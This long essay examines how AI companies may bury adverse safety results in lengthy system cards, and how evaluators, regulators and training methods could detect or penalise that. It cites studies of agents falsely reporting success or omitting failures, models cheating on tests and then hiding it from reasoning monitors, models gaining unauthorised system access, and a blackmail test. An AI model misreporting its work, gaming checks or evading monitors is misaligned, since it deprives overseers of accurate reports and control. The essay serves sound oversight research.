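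## How could an evaluator detect obfuscation by volume?

There seems to be no standard test for obfuscation by volume. An evaluator would have to assemble one from methods that researchers developed for other purposes, such as tracking changes in company policies or checking AI agents' reports. The Fog index, file size and bloat would help little, because they don't show whether readers find the bad news.

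### Listing the findings

The evaluator first needs a list of the document's material findings, compiled by people who did not write the document. For a system card, two outsiders could each read the whole document, note every result that would probably change a particular reader's decision, and then reconcile their lists. They should label each finding adverse or favourable and rate its importance before they check whether it appears in the summary.

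A list taken from the document can't include anything the company left out. An evaluator could instead draw the list from internal test records, if they have access to them, or from public records of harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), for example, compares 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors.

*Whose Risks Count?* also applies strict rules about what counts as disclosure. A sentence that fits several incidents equally well counts for none of them, and a filing that mentions the AI system only favourably doesn't count either. These rules would suit a system card's summary too. If five safety scores fell and the company wrote only that "some scores fell", it would get no credit for disclosing any of them.

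The evaluator should publish the list and the rules before measuring anything, because it would otherwise be easy to drop findings that don't fit a suspicion. For *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, a test of AI work reports, Rocchia (2026) published the cases, code and rules before collecting the model's answers.

### Timed readers, the summary and position

The most direct method is to measure what readers learn. The evaluator gives one group a fixed time with the card, perhaps 30 minutes, and lets another group take as long as it likes. Both groups then answer questions about the listed findings. The evaluator should begin with an open question, such as "What got worse since the last model?", because readers asked about self-harm scores would know what to search for.

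People in a hurry also do worse on short documents, so a gap between these two groups doesn't show that volume caused it. A third group should get the same 30 minutes with a shorter version of the card that keeps every finding and the details needed to interpret it but omits the low-value text. In the earlier notation, this group's score estimates *q*, and the score of the timed group with the published card estimates *p*.

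The evaluator also measures summary coverage, the share of findings that appear in the opening summary, separately for adverse and favourable findings. Any summary of a 300-page card has to leave things out, so low coverage of adverse findings is suspicious only if coverage of favourable findings is higher.

Adverse findings may also appear later in the text than favourable ones. A permutation test shows how easily this could happen by chance. Suppose a chapter has six findings, and the three adverse ones all come after the three favourable ones. Only one of the 20 possible arrangements puts all three adverse findings last, so a random order would do this 5% of the time. If a second chapter has the same pattern, the chance of both is 1 in 400. For longer lists, a computer can shuffle the labels thousands of times and count how often the adverse findings come at least as late as they do in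 the real document.

The computer should shuffle labels only within chapters. Anthropic put the capabilities chapter near the end of its June 2026 card, and favourable results are likely to be concentrated there. Shuffling across chapters could therefore make the good news look buried and hide a pattern within the safety chapters. Depth is also weaker evidence than the readers' scores, because a reader can reach page 200 quickly if the contents list includes it.

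### Changes since the previous edition

Finally, the evaluator compares the card with the previous edition. The sentence-matching method that Tao and colleagues used on privacy policies would show how much text is repeated and whether changed scores appear in familiar passages that regular readers tend to skip.

Readers may also rely on the company's own account of what has changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much these accounts leave out when AI developers revise their safety frameworks, which set out how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 pairs of consecutive versions and counted a change as material if it altered, for instance, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how binding it was. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this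 commitment had changed, and in which direction.

Companies had published an account of what changed for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes. They left out 30% of these changes entirely, and for another 34% they named the commitment or its general type without properly explaining the change. They left out or did not properly explain 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. For example, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for how much a model speeds up AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

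An evaluator can find such a change in the published text only by comparing two long documents. A redline, a copy with every edit marked, removes most of that work. Anthropic published one with a revision that contained five material changes. The redline showed all five, but the company's written accounts of the revision did not identify two of them.

The exact percentages depend on judgement. Zhu coded the changes with help from Claude models, and no other person coded them independently. Two other Claude models checked a sample of 50. They often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, but agreed 94% of the time on whether it had pointed to the change at all.

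Zhu excluded system cards, so an evaluator would have to adapt the method by tracing test results instead of commitments. The evaluator would then check whether the company's account of the new card mentions each score that has fallen.

### A worked example

Suppose outsiders identify 12 adverse and 12 favourable findings in a system card. The summary includes five of the adverse findings and ten of the favourable ones, so coverage is 42% and 83% respectively. Readers given 30 minutes answer 45% of the questions correctly, while readers with no time limit answer 90% correctly.

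The unhurried readers' score shows that the card contains the information and that people can understand it, so omission and jargon are not the main problem. The timed readers' score of 45% shows that someone with half an hour misses more than half of what the outsiders considered important. That score could overstate what the timed readers found. If each question had four options, readers who knew about 27% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 45%.

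The 45-point gap could still have several causes, so the evaluator needs to test the shorter version too. If timed readers of that version score 80%, the low-value text lowers scores by 35 points, and most of the gap is due to volume. If they score 50%, the low-value text lowers scores by only five points, and the gap is mainly due to the difficulty of absorbing the rest of the card in half an hour. About 30 readers in each group would usually be enough to tell 45% from 80% on a single question, but telling 45% from 50% would take more than 1,500 in each group.

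The evaluator should also separate the timed readers' scores for favourable and adverse findings. An average of 45% could come from 45% on both, in which case the card is too long for its readers. It could also come from 60% on favourable findings and 30% on adverse ones, which would be much more worrying.

The difference in summary coverage looks large but could be due to chance. Choosing 15 of the 24 findings at random for the summary would produce a split at least this uneven about 9% of the time. If the company's next two cards had the same split with different findings, the figure would fall below 1%. If the five adverse findings in the summary are rated the most serious and the other seven are rated minor, the company may have summarised its card well.

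None of these results would show that anyone meant to hide anything. A company might ask each team for its main achievements and build the summary from the replies, which would favour good news even if nobody planned it. Zhu faced the same problem with weakened commitments and did not infer intent, because changelog writers may just be keen to promote the new measures.

### Planted failures in work reports

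An evaluator can plant a failure in an AI agent's task and see how the agent reports it. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Junru Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhu who wrote *Silent Revision*) tested six models on 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a test program had crashed. With ordinary instructions, the models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of replies. This fell to 9.3% when the researchers told the models not to make unsupported claims, and to 0.8% when the models had to fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

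Among the first three models tested, the rate of false claims was 85% when the user insisted on a choice between fixed answers and close to zero when the request was neutral. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

A planted-failure test should also include tasks in which nothing went wrong. Otherwise, a model that always reported a problem would get a perfect score. Rocchia used 100 records of an agent's work in which a database query never returned its results, and paired each with a nearly identical record in which it did. The user then asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, a question that only the query's results could answer.

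| Added instruction | Left the problem out | Mentioned it but answered with old data | Said the answer was not yet available |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 25% | 2% |
| "Be honest in your response." | 9% | 83% | 8% |
| Attach a list of findings | 78% | 18% | 4% |
| Attach a list of findings and unresolved items | 70% | 26% | 4% |

When Rocchia asked the model directly whether any data was missing, it correctly answered yes for all 110 records that had passed the structural checks, and it raised no false alarms in 400 answers about the records without a failure. But when Rocchia asked for a list of unresolved items, the model reported none in about 70% of cases. So including a field for problems in a form doesn't guarantee that the model will report them, although the four fields worked well in *Failure-Transparent Agents*.

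Like Anthropic's summary-honesty test, these tests don't measure whether a reader would notice the failure. To test for obfuscation by volume, the evaluator would have to give people two minutes with each report, ask them what went wrong, and compare their answers with those of people who read a version without the low-value sentences.

Planted failures may also differ from those in real work, so some researchers check real reports against records of what the agent did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes a report in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash left out four regressions that it had itself recorded. These findings concern false claims and omissions rather than obfuscation by volume.

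Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much coding agents left out of their reports across 5,115 sessions. The typical session had 59 actions and ended with a report containing four claims. On average, the agents mentioned about one action in eleven. This is weak evidence of concealment, because most actions are routine and a report that mentioned them all would be as long as the record. An evaluator would need to list the actions that matter to the user and check whether the report mentions them. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) does this for one kind of action, by counting cases in which an agent runs a destructive command and never mentions it.

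### Measuring reasoning traces

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes two scores for reasoning traces, each from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether the user can follow the text. Coverage, which is unrelated to summary coverage, measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. For example, if the question is about a triangle with sides of 3 and 4, a trace that reads only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it omits the steps that lead to 25.

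An AI model assigns the scores. To check its scoring, the researchers damaged good traces. Legibility scores fell when they put the text into code or an invented language, and coverage scores fell when they removed important steps. They then scored traces from five models on hard questions that the models had answered correctly. Average scores ranged from 95% to almost 100% of the maximum. These were 2025 models. Newer ones may do worse, given how hard some of Mythos 5's reasoning is to read.

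An evaluator can infer little about volume from high scores, because the researchers chose not to penalise long traces. They suggest that a model might still lose points for hiding an incriminating step among irrelevant text, if the trace became hard to follow or the scoring model couldn't find the step. But they don't report testing this, and a scoring model that reads every word may find a step that a person would miss.

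*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer traces typically make it easier for a monitor to detect misbehaviour. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests models trained to reason more briefly, partly by measuring whether a trace helps an observer predict how the model will answer a similar question. An evaluator could adapt this measure to test for obfuscation by volume by letting the observer read only 500 words of a trace. If a shortened trace helped the observer more than the full one under this limit, the extra text would be making prediction harder.

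OpenAI has made such work easier to repeat by releasing most of the datasets from its own tests of reasoning traces, along with code for scoring the results (Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026).

### Automated scoring and its errors

Reading every card and report by hand is slow, so evaluators will want AI models to do some of the scoring. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) presents a system that searches for public documentation about an AI model and checks it against a list of topics, such as child safety and deception. Three language models label each topic "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the system uses the majority label. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

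The system would not detect buried information, because a full description of a drop in a safety score would get the best label even if it appeared on page 300. The researchers acknowledge that companies could tailor their disclosures to get better labels. They think the requirement for detail makes this harder, but a company could meet that requirement by adding more pages.

Mamirov and colleagues also report no comparison between the labels and human judgement, so the error rate is unknown. They give the number of topics as 23 in the text but list 36 in a table. A majority vote corrects errors only if the three models make different ones. If the models choose between two labels and each is independently wrong 20% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 10% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, it will still be wrong 20% of the time.

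Other studies show that an unchecked AI judge can mislead badly. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked a model whether the record of an agent's work supported claims in the agent's report. The model accepted 67% of a sample of 99 claims, while a person who checked the same claims accepted 36%. Rocchia checked a sample of the AI judge's verdicts by hand and confirmed only 11 of 15 in the table's last column, so that column's figures are unreliable.

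AI judges can do much better with detailed instructions. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether a report contained any unfaithful claims, and it found 60% of those that human annotators had identified. When the researchers gave the same model a procedure based on the kinds of false claim they had seen before, it found 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. A check that works well may still not apply to new kinds of document. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which uses a model to classify what companies write about AI in their annual reports, tested that model on 474 passages labelled by people, all from large companies' reports published in 2023 and 2024.

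### Do AI readers remove the problem?

An AI model can read a 319-page card at once and answer questions about it, so a customer can ask for the self-harm score instead of searching for it on page 79. Researchers test this ability by planting a fact in a long text and asking the model for it. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that this test has become too easy to distinguish between strong models.

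Models find it harder to combine facts from many parts of a document, which they have to do to answer "What got worse?" *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that the best models have not yet mastered a test of this kind, and that performance begins to fall at about 40,000 tokens, or roughly 30,000 words. The June card is probably more than twice as long. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test, models did worst on some tasks when the answer was in the middle of the text. These tests covered GPT-5.4 and other older models, and models have improved since.

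An AI reader can also find a fact without using it. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, wrote a paragraph about a specific financial risk, such as a costly legal settlement, for each of 12 US companies. They put it into a short extract from the company's annual report and asked a model whether to buy or sell the shares. Then they added more and more text that had nothing to do with the company. They measured the paragraph's influence as

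Influence = (judgment with the risk paragraph) − (average judgment with a neutral paragraph in its place)

In a document of 2,000 tokens, the paragraph raised the model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points. The effect fell to 0.5 points at 8,000 tokens and 0.4 at 128,000, which is no more than an irrelevant paragraph might cause. But when the researchers asked about the risk directly, the model described it correctly for all 12 companies. This comes very close to directly testing obfuscation by volume for an AI reader, because only the amount of irrelevant text changed.

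That model was small. In a larger one, the effect was still 3.4 points at 128,000 tokens, and a commercial model's reaction, measured differently, fell by about half instead of disappearing. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better. But Liu and Liu show that an evaluator can't assume an AI reader has taken a risk into account just because it can quote it.

The risk's influence also depends on how people use the model. When Liu and Liu had the model summarise the document in pieces before deciding, the risk had no influence at any document length, because the summaries left it out. When they put a short, structured restatement of the risk just before the question, its effect at 128,000 tokens rose to 8.5 points. A customer could do something similar by asking a model to list every result that got worse, with page numbers, before asking whether to use the product. The model might then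 overreact, since 8.5 points is more than twice the effect in the shortest document.

Research on medical records also suggests that AI summaries can lose important facts. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, report that omissions are now the most common failure when language models summarise patients' records. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026) describes a patient whose systolic blood pressure reached 177, well above the limit of 140. The model wrote in its summary that blood pressure had "remained within normal limits".

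Lin and colleagues trained a program to catch such omissions, using summaries that doctors had written before language models were widely used. It learned which sentences doctors tend to include, and it flags similar ones that are missing from an AI summary, at a cost of 3 to 13 cents each. This method would be harder to apply to system cards, because there is no large archive of independent summaries to train on. The outsiders' list of material findings could serve as a check instead, but someone would have to make a new one for each card.

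Companies may also start writing for AI readers. Liu and Liu cite a 2023 study by Cao and colleagues, which found that companies changed how they wrote their filings once machines commonly read them. Writing for machines could help human readers if it led to clearer tables and labels. But a company that expects customers to ask a chatbot about its card could repeat reassuring phrases throughout the text, hoping the chatbot will use them in its answers. An evaluator could check for this by giving the timed test's questions to the AI models that customers use, once with the published card and once with the shorter version.

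## How could it be penalised without rewarding silence?

A penalty on long documents would favour companies that publish very little. Suppose a regulator wants AI companies to report 20 safety results, and gives each system card one point per result but deducts 0.06 points per page. A company that reports all 20 results in 300 pages scores 20 − 18 = 2, while a rival that reports five of them in 20 pages scores 5 − 1.2 = 3.8. Rewarding length instead would let any company raise its score by padding.

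The regulator could avoid both problems by grading each result instead of the whole card. A result might earn two points if it appears in a summary of at most two pages, one point if it appears anywhere else, and none if it is missing. If the first company puts eight results in its summary and the other 12 elsewhere, it scores (8 × 2) + 12 = 28, while the rival can't score more than 10. The first company would gain points by moving results into the summary and lose points by deleting them, and padding wouldn't change its score. But the regulator would have to list the 20 results in advance to know which are missing.

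### Public indexes

The two best-known public rankings of AI companies don't work this way. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives a company up to 100 points, one for each yes-or-no indicator it satisfies. The average score in 2025 was 40, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). The index penalises silence but not burying, since a fact earns the same point on page 1 as on page 300 and page counts don't affect the score.

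The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, counted pages for its summer 2025 AI Safety Index. The table lists these counts next to the overall grades.

| Company | Length of model document | Pages on safety and dangerous abilities | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 122 | 46.5 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 31.5 | 23 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 17 | 10 | C− |
| Meta | 14.5 | 3 | D |
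| xAI | No card | 0 | D |
| Zhipu AI | 12.5 | 1 | F |
| DeepSeek | 22 | 0 | F |

A panel of experts chose the grades after reading evidence on many subjects, including governance and whistleblowing, and no formula linked grades to page counts. Length alone wasn't enough for a good grade, since DeepSeek's 22 pages got an F and xAI got a better grade with no card at all. The top four companies rank in the same order by grade, by length and by pages on safety. The experts may have been impressed by length or by the tests that filled the pages, and seven companies are too few to tell which.

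### What securities law has tried

Financial regulators have worried about the volume of disclosures for 50 years. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a shareholder complained that a document asking investors to approve a takeover had left out facts about how much control the buyer already had. A lower court had required companies to disclose anything a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this threshold too low and required a substantial likelihood that the shareholder "would" consider it important. It warned that under the lower threshold, managers afraid of being sued might bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

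The ruling gave companies less reason to pad their documents but didn't punish padding. Annual reports still roughly doubled in length between 1996 and 2013, largely because of new disclosure rules.

The buried-facts doctrine allows courts to act against a disclosure even when the facts are technically in it. *Blanchette v. Providence & Worcester Co.* (1977) concerned a railway whose charter gave large shareholders fewer votes per share than small ones. The trustees of a bankrupt rail company held 9,551 of the 35,000 shares but had only about 525 votes under the charter. In July 1976 a state court struck down the charter's voting rules and gave every share one vote. Within months, the railway's managers offered shareholders stock in a new company that had the old voting rules.

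On page 3 of the prospectus, the managers wrote that the new shares would have voting provisions similar to those "presently applicable". They did not mention until the next-to-last page, in a note to the accounts, that each existing share now had one vote. The federal court in Delaware called this information buried and halted the offer.

The managers had already tried to fix the problem by sending a letter that described the voting rights accurately. The court found the letter inadequate because it didn't tell shareholders which statements in the prospectus were wrong. Holders of 18,702 shares had accepted the offer by 5 January 1977, and none of them withdrew in the 12 days after the letter went out. Many may have been content, since the old rules favoured small shareholders, but their inaction suggests that a late correction is less effective than a clear first page.

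*Questions Raised on Required Clarity of Disclosures in SEC Filings* (Greco, 2017) explains that courts seldom use the doctrine and have refused to set a fixed rule for when a fact is buried. Two decisions from March 2017 show how hard the outcome is to predict. In one, Delaware's Court of Chancery stopped a shareholder vote because investors could work out an adviser's fee of about $5.6 million only by combining a table in one document with a percentage roughly 100 pages into another. Two weeks earlier, the same court had accepted the disclosure of a bank's shareholding in a separate 319-page filing. Greco explains the difference partly by importance, because the bank's stake created no serious conflict of interest, and partly by whether investors would know where to look.

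By that reasoning, the result on browser attacks in the June card is a borderline case. The summary was more reassuring than the figures on page 97, but unlike the railway's, it wasn't false, and the card had a contents list. The doctrine also protects investors, not customers, so a customer who deployed a vulnerable browser agent could not rely on it.

### Plain words, short summaries and page limits

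Since 1998 the SEC has required short sentences, everyday words and active verbs in the most important parts of a prospectus, including its summary and risk section. The rule does not address overall length. Loughran and McDonald found that companies did write more plainly afterwards, but it is less clear whether this helped readers. *The Inconsistent Effects of Plain English Disclosures on Nonprofessional Investors' Risk Judgments* (2018) analysed 359 responses from amateur investors and found that the effect of readable text depended on the type of risk.

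To deal with length, the SEC (2020) requires companies whose risk section is longer than 15 pages to add a summary of no more than two pages. The law firm White & Case quotes the rule as requiring "concise, bulleted or numbered statements" near the front. Companies must also group their risks under headings and put generic risks at the end.

Risk sections grew anyway. Cooley's *Did The SEC's Rule Changes Succeed In Transforming The Risk Factors Section?* (2023) describes a study of 439 large US companies by researchers at Deloitte and the University of Southern California. The average section grew from about 12 pages to almost 13.5, and 77% of companies wrote more in the first year. More than 75 companies put between 20 and 45 risks under a single heading, which defeats the purpose of headings. The pandemic, the war in Ukraine and new concern about climate risk gave companies more to write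 about, so the sections might have grown even faster without the rule.

Only about a fifth of the companies had sections long enough to need a summary, and the summaries may not have helped much. The American Accounting Association's *Connecting the Dots* reports an experiment in which 100 retail investors used a modified annual report. A summary like the SEC's did not change their judgments, but links between each risk and the related figures in the accounts did. The sample was small, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect from the summary. Still, readers would learn something new from a list of test scores that had fallen, whereas a typical risk summary lists things that could go wrong, most of which investors would have guessed.

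The European Union has gone further by capping prospectus summaries at seven pages and, since June 2026, most share prospectuses at 300. It is too early to know whether the 300-page limit works. Companies can avoid part of it because material they include by referring to another document doesn't count. An AI company under a similar limit could move chapters of its system card into separate documents and refer to them.

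### An AI company's prospectus

These rules now apply to a leading AI developer, Anthropic, which completed its initial public offering on 20 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the prospectus has 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. At 250 words a minute, they would take more than four and a half hours to read. The summary is limited to two pages however long the risk section is, so Anthropic had to summarise more than 90 pages in two.

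Readers disagreed about how candid the result was. Mills called it unusually candid and pointed to warnings about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the result downplayed the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and considered most of the text in such filings repetitive boilerplate. Both can be right, because a few sentences of frank warning take up very little of 69,800 words.

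Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected instead that the prospectus covers harm to the public only where it might cost Anthropic money. For example, it mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions their loss of skills. Chakravorti proposed a separate "Public Risk Statement" that would explain, among other things, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. The evidence for gaps in the prospectus comes partly from Chakravorti's own register of AI harms, but the point that the prospectus is written for investors doesn't depend on the register, because securities law defines material information by what matters to an investor, not to the public.

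Chakravorti notes that Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that opponents in lawsuits could cite its public statements about the dangers of AI. If courts treat a frank system card mainly as evidence against its publisher, other companies will learn to publish less.

### What AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow the California text closely, has similar requirements. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes system cards as already compulsory under both laws.

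SB 53 requires companies to publish the report "clearly and conspicuously", but it lets them put the required information inside a larger document, such as a system card. It sets no length limit and doesn't say where in the card the summary of results should go. A company could therefore comply by putting the summary in a single paragraph on page 200.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A court might apply the logic of the buried-facts doctrine and find a reassuring summary misleading because the bad result appeared too far from it. No court seems to have tested this. Most of the regressions in Anthropic's June card would fall outside the ban, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single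 incident.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI send the EU's AI Office a full safety report on each of their most capable models. They also publish a summary where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. This gives them less need to write one document for both regulators and customers. But the public then depends on what the company chooses to summarise, and the Code doesn't require the summary to list adverse findings.

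SEC staff read a prospectus before the company can sell shares, and they can tell the company to explain something more clearly or move it to the front. This is the SEC's most practical tool, and none of these laws gives a regulator an equivalent. AI regulators in California receive some reports from companies but don't approve the text of a system card before publication.

### Listing the bad results first

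The simplest reform would be to require the opening summary to list every result that got worse, with figures and page numbers. An entry for the June card might have read: "6.5% of attacks on browser agents succeeded with current safeguards, up from 2.0% for Mythos Preview and 0.5% for Opus 4.8 (page 97)." All five regressions would have fitted in about a third of a page.

Some entries would be false alarms. If a card has 200 scores that readers can compare with an earlier model's, and nothing has really changed, about five will look significantly worse by chance at the usual 95% level. Five entries is still a short list, and the company could state the margin of error beside each figure.

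A company could evade the rule by dropping a test that its new model would fail, so the list should also include tests that the company has removed or changed since the last card. Anthropic's summary-honesty test would have been on that list when it disappeared from the July and September cards. Someone outside the company should check the list against a marked-up comparison of the old and new cards, because Zhu often found gaps in companies' own accounts of their changes.

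Fixed templates would help readers find the same result in the same place in every card. The most developed template for AI is STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025. Its first version covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Companies would report, for instance, how they ran the test, how they tried to get the model's best performance and how people did on the same tasks. Readers could then compare two companies' answers. A template won't necessarily make a card shorter, since many companies now leave out details that STREAM includes. Companies could also fill in the template with stock phrases, much as some put 45 risks under one heading.

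Vishwarupe and colleagues would penalise silence more directly. They want NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to require papers to list each safety claim and the evidence needed to check it. Authors would normally publish this evidence. If it were too dangerous to release, they would show it to approved reviewers in confidence. If they could do neither, they could still report the result but could not use it to argue that a model was safe enough to release.

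This rule would work for system cards too. A company that rated a risk "low" but showed nobody the evidence would have to describe the rating as its own opinion, so it would gain little by withholding evidence. A company with a real security reason for secrecy could still get credit by satisfying a reviewer. The hard part would be finding reviewers whom both companies and readers trusted.

### Outside reviewers

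Reviewers with access to internal records can catch omissions as well as buried results. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditor must trust the company. They say the best current audits reach the lowest level, and they recommend the second for the most advanced companies in the near future. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which is not yet technically feasible.

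Brundage and colleagues also want audit reports to follow a standard structure, state their scope, confidence and conclusions clearly, and expire when the facts behind them change. Otherwise an auditor could produce another 200 pages that nobody reads. The most useful addition would probably be a single signed page in which the auditor lists the worst findings and says whether the company's summary is fair. METR did something close to this when it suggested replacing "not yet by a factor of 2" with "roughly two".

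Anthropic proposes that the law require each developer to hire at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. The developer would presumably choose and pay the evaluator, and evaluators who depend on repeat business have a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to reduce this pressure, such as standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before auditors take jobs at companies they audited.

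### Is a shoddy card better than none?

Critics can only find fault with what a company publishes. If a company gets a week of bad press for a careless 300-page card while a rival that released no card gets none, both will conclude that publishing was a mistake. The most open companies would suffer most from closer scrutiny, and the leading developers could end up telling the public less than they do now. On this argument, nobody should treat a company more harshly for publishing a shoddy card than for publishing none.

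Critics can follow this principle without softening their objections to a card if they also name the competitors that have not said whether they had the same problem. Someone who criticises the figure for browser attacks in Anthropic's card, for example, could also ask every other company that sells a browser agent for its own figure.

The argument is weaker when a card is misleading. Customers with no card know they lack information, whereas a reassuring summary may persuade them to skip their own tests. A fair scoring system should therefore give negative points to false or misleading statements, zero to silence, a little credit to a buried result and full credit to a prominent one. Regulators could reinforce this order by reducing penalties for companies that prominently disclose the problem themselves, as the SEC already does for some companies that report their own violations.

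A scoring system with a fixed list still gives a company no reason to look for new problems. Nobody had asked Anthropic to test whether Opus 4 would blackmail an engineer, and the company got a lot of bad publicity for doing so. An index could offset this slightly by awarding extra points for adverse findings that aren't on its list.

### Correcting for length when scoring models

Developers face the same dilemma when they train models. Human and AI judges often prefer longer answers, but a plain penalty for length can make answers worse, as it did for Lamparth and colleagues' small model.

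A more careful method estimates how much of a model's score is due to length and removes that part. Dubois and colleagues introduced it in 2024 for AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a standard model. In simplified form, the chance that the judge prefers the tested model is

1 / (1 + e^−(*q* + *bt* + *d*))

Here *q* is the difference in quality between the two models, *t* is the difference in length between their answers, *b* is how strongly length affects the judge, and *d* allows for some questions suiting one model better. The researchers estimate these values from many comparisons, then set *t* to zero and recalculate the score. If *q* is 0.12, *bt* is 0.5 and *d* is zero, the tested model wins 65% of comparisons before the correction and 53% after it.

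Dubois and colleagues tested the method by telling one version of GPT-4 to be brief or wordy. Depending on the instruction, its score ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after. The correction removed most, but not all, of the reward for padding.

The method can also remove credit a model deserves. If its answers are longer because they include warnings the other model left out, the formula may attribute some of the judge's preference to length. The method also doesn't penalise silence, because an agent that omits a failed test from its report loses no points unless the judge knows the test failed.

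### Rewarding what the reader learns

Developers could instead reward a model for what a reader learns from its report. After an agent finished a job, a separate program would use the record of its actions to write questions such as "Which records were not copied?" A second model would then answer them twice, once after reading only the first 100 words of the report and once after reading all of it. The agent's reward would be

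Reward = ½ × (share correct after 100 words) + ½ × (share correct after the full report)

An earlier example was an agent that skipped 340 of a shop's 12,000 customer records. If the only question is what it left undone, its report earns 1 for opening with the skipped records, ½ for mentioning them after six paragraphs, and 0 for omitting them. This is the same order as the two points, one point and none for a system card. A false claim that all 12,000 records were copied should earn less than zero, so the developer would have to subtract points whenever the report led the reader to a wrong answer.

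Some research suggests that training of this kind can work. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to solve school maths problems in a way that a weaker model could check. When they rewarded the model only for correct answers, people with limited time made more mistakes in judging its solutions. Training it to be checkable made the solutions easier for people to judge but somewhat less accurate. However, the solutions were short, and none involved a failure hidden in a long account of successful work.

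The reward also depends on the questions and the reader. An agent that could guess the questions would learn to answer those and neglect everything else, so the questions should vary from job to job. The second model may understand shorthand that would baffle a shop owner, so developers would have to check regularly that people can also answer the questions from the same 100 words.

### Leaving the reasoning trace alone

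Developers should be much more careful about shortening reasoning traces than about shortening reports. Traces are often evidence for automated monitors, which, unlike a report's busy readers, can read everything and tend to detect misbehaviour more easily in longer traces.

A length penalty could remove the most useful evidence first. Suppose a model writes, "The tests only check two cases, so I'll just hard-code those answers." This sentence is very useful to a monitor, but once the model has learned the trick, it may no longer need to write it down. If every word slightly reduces the reward, training will favour traces without that sentence. Steps the model needs to reach its answer should be more likely to remain. A much shorter trace could therefore still contain a full calculation but no longer reveal that the model had cheated.

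Directly penalising suspicious sentences can be worse. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained a model not to write about cheating in its reasoning trace, and it sometimes kept cheating without mentioning it.

Developers still have a strong reason to shorten traces, because longer ones cost more and take longer to generate, and some training for shorter reasoning does little harm to monitoring. Before adopting a length penalty, they can test whether it makes cheating harder to catch. They would train one copy of the model with the penalty and one without, give both planted opportunities to cheat, and compare how often a monitor catches each copy when it does. If the monitor caught 90% of cheating in the long traces and only 60% in the short ones, the developer would know that the penalty had weakened monitoring, and by how much.
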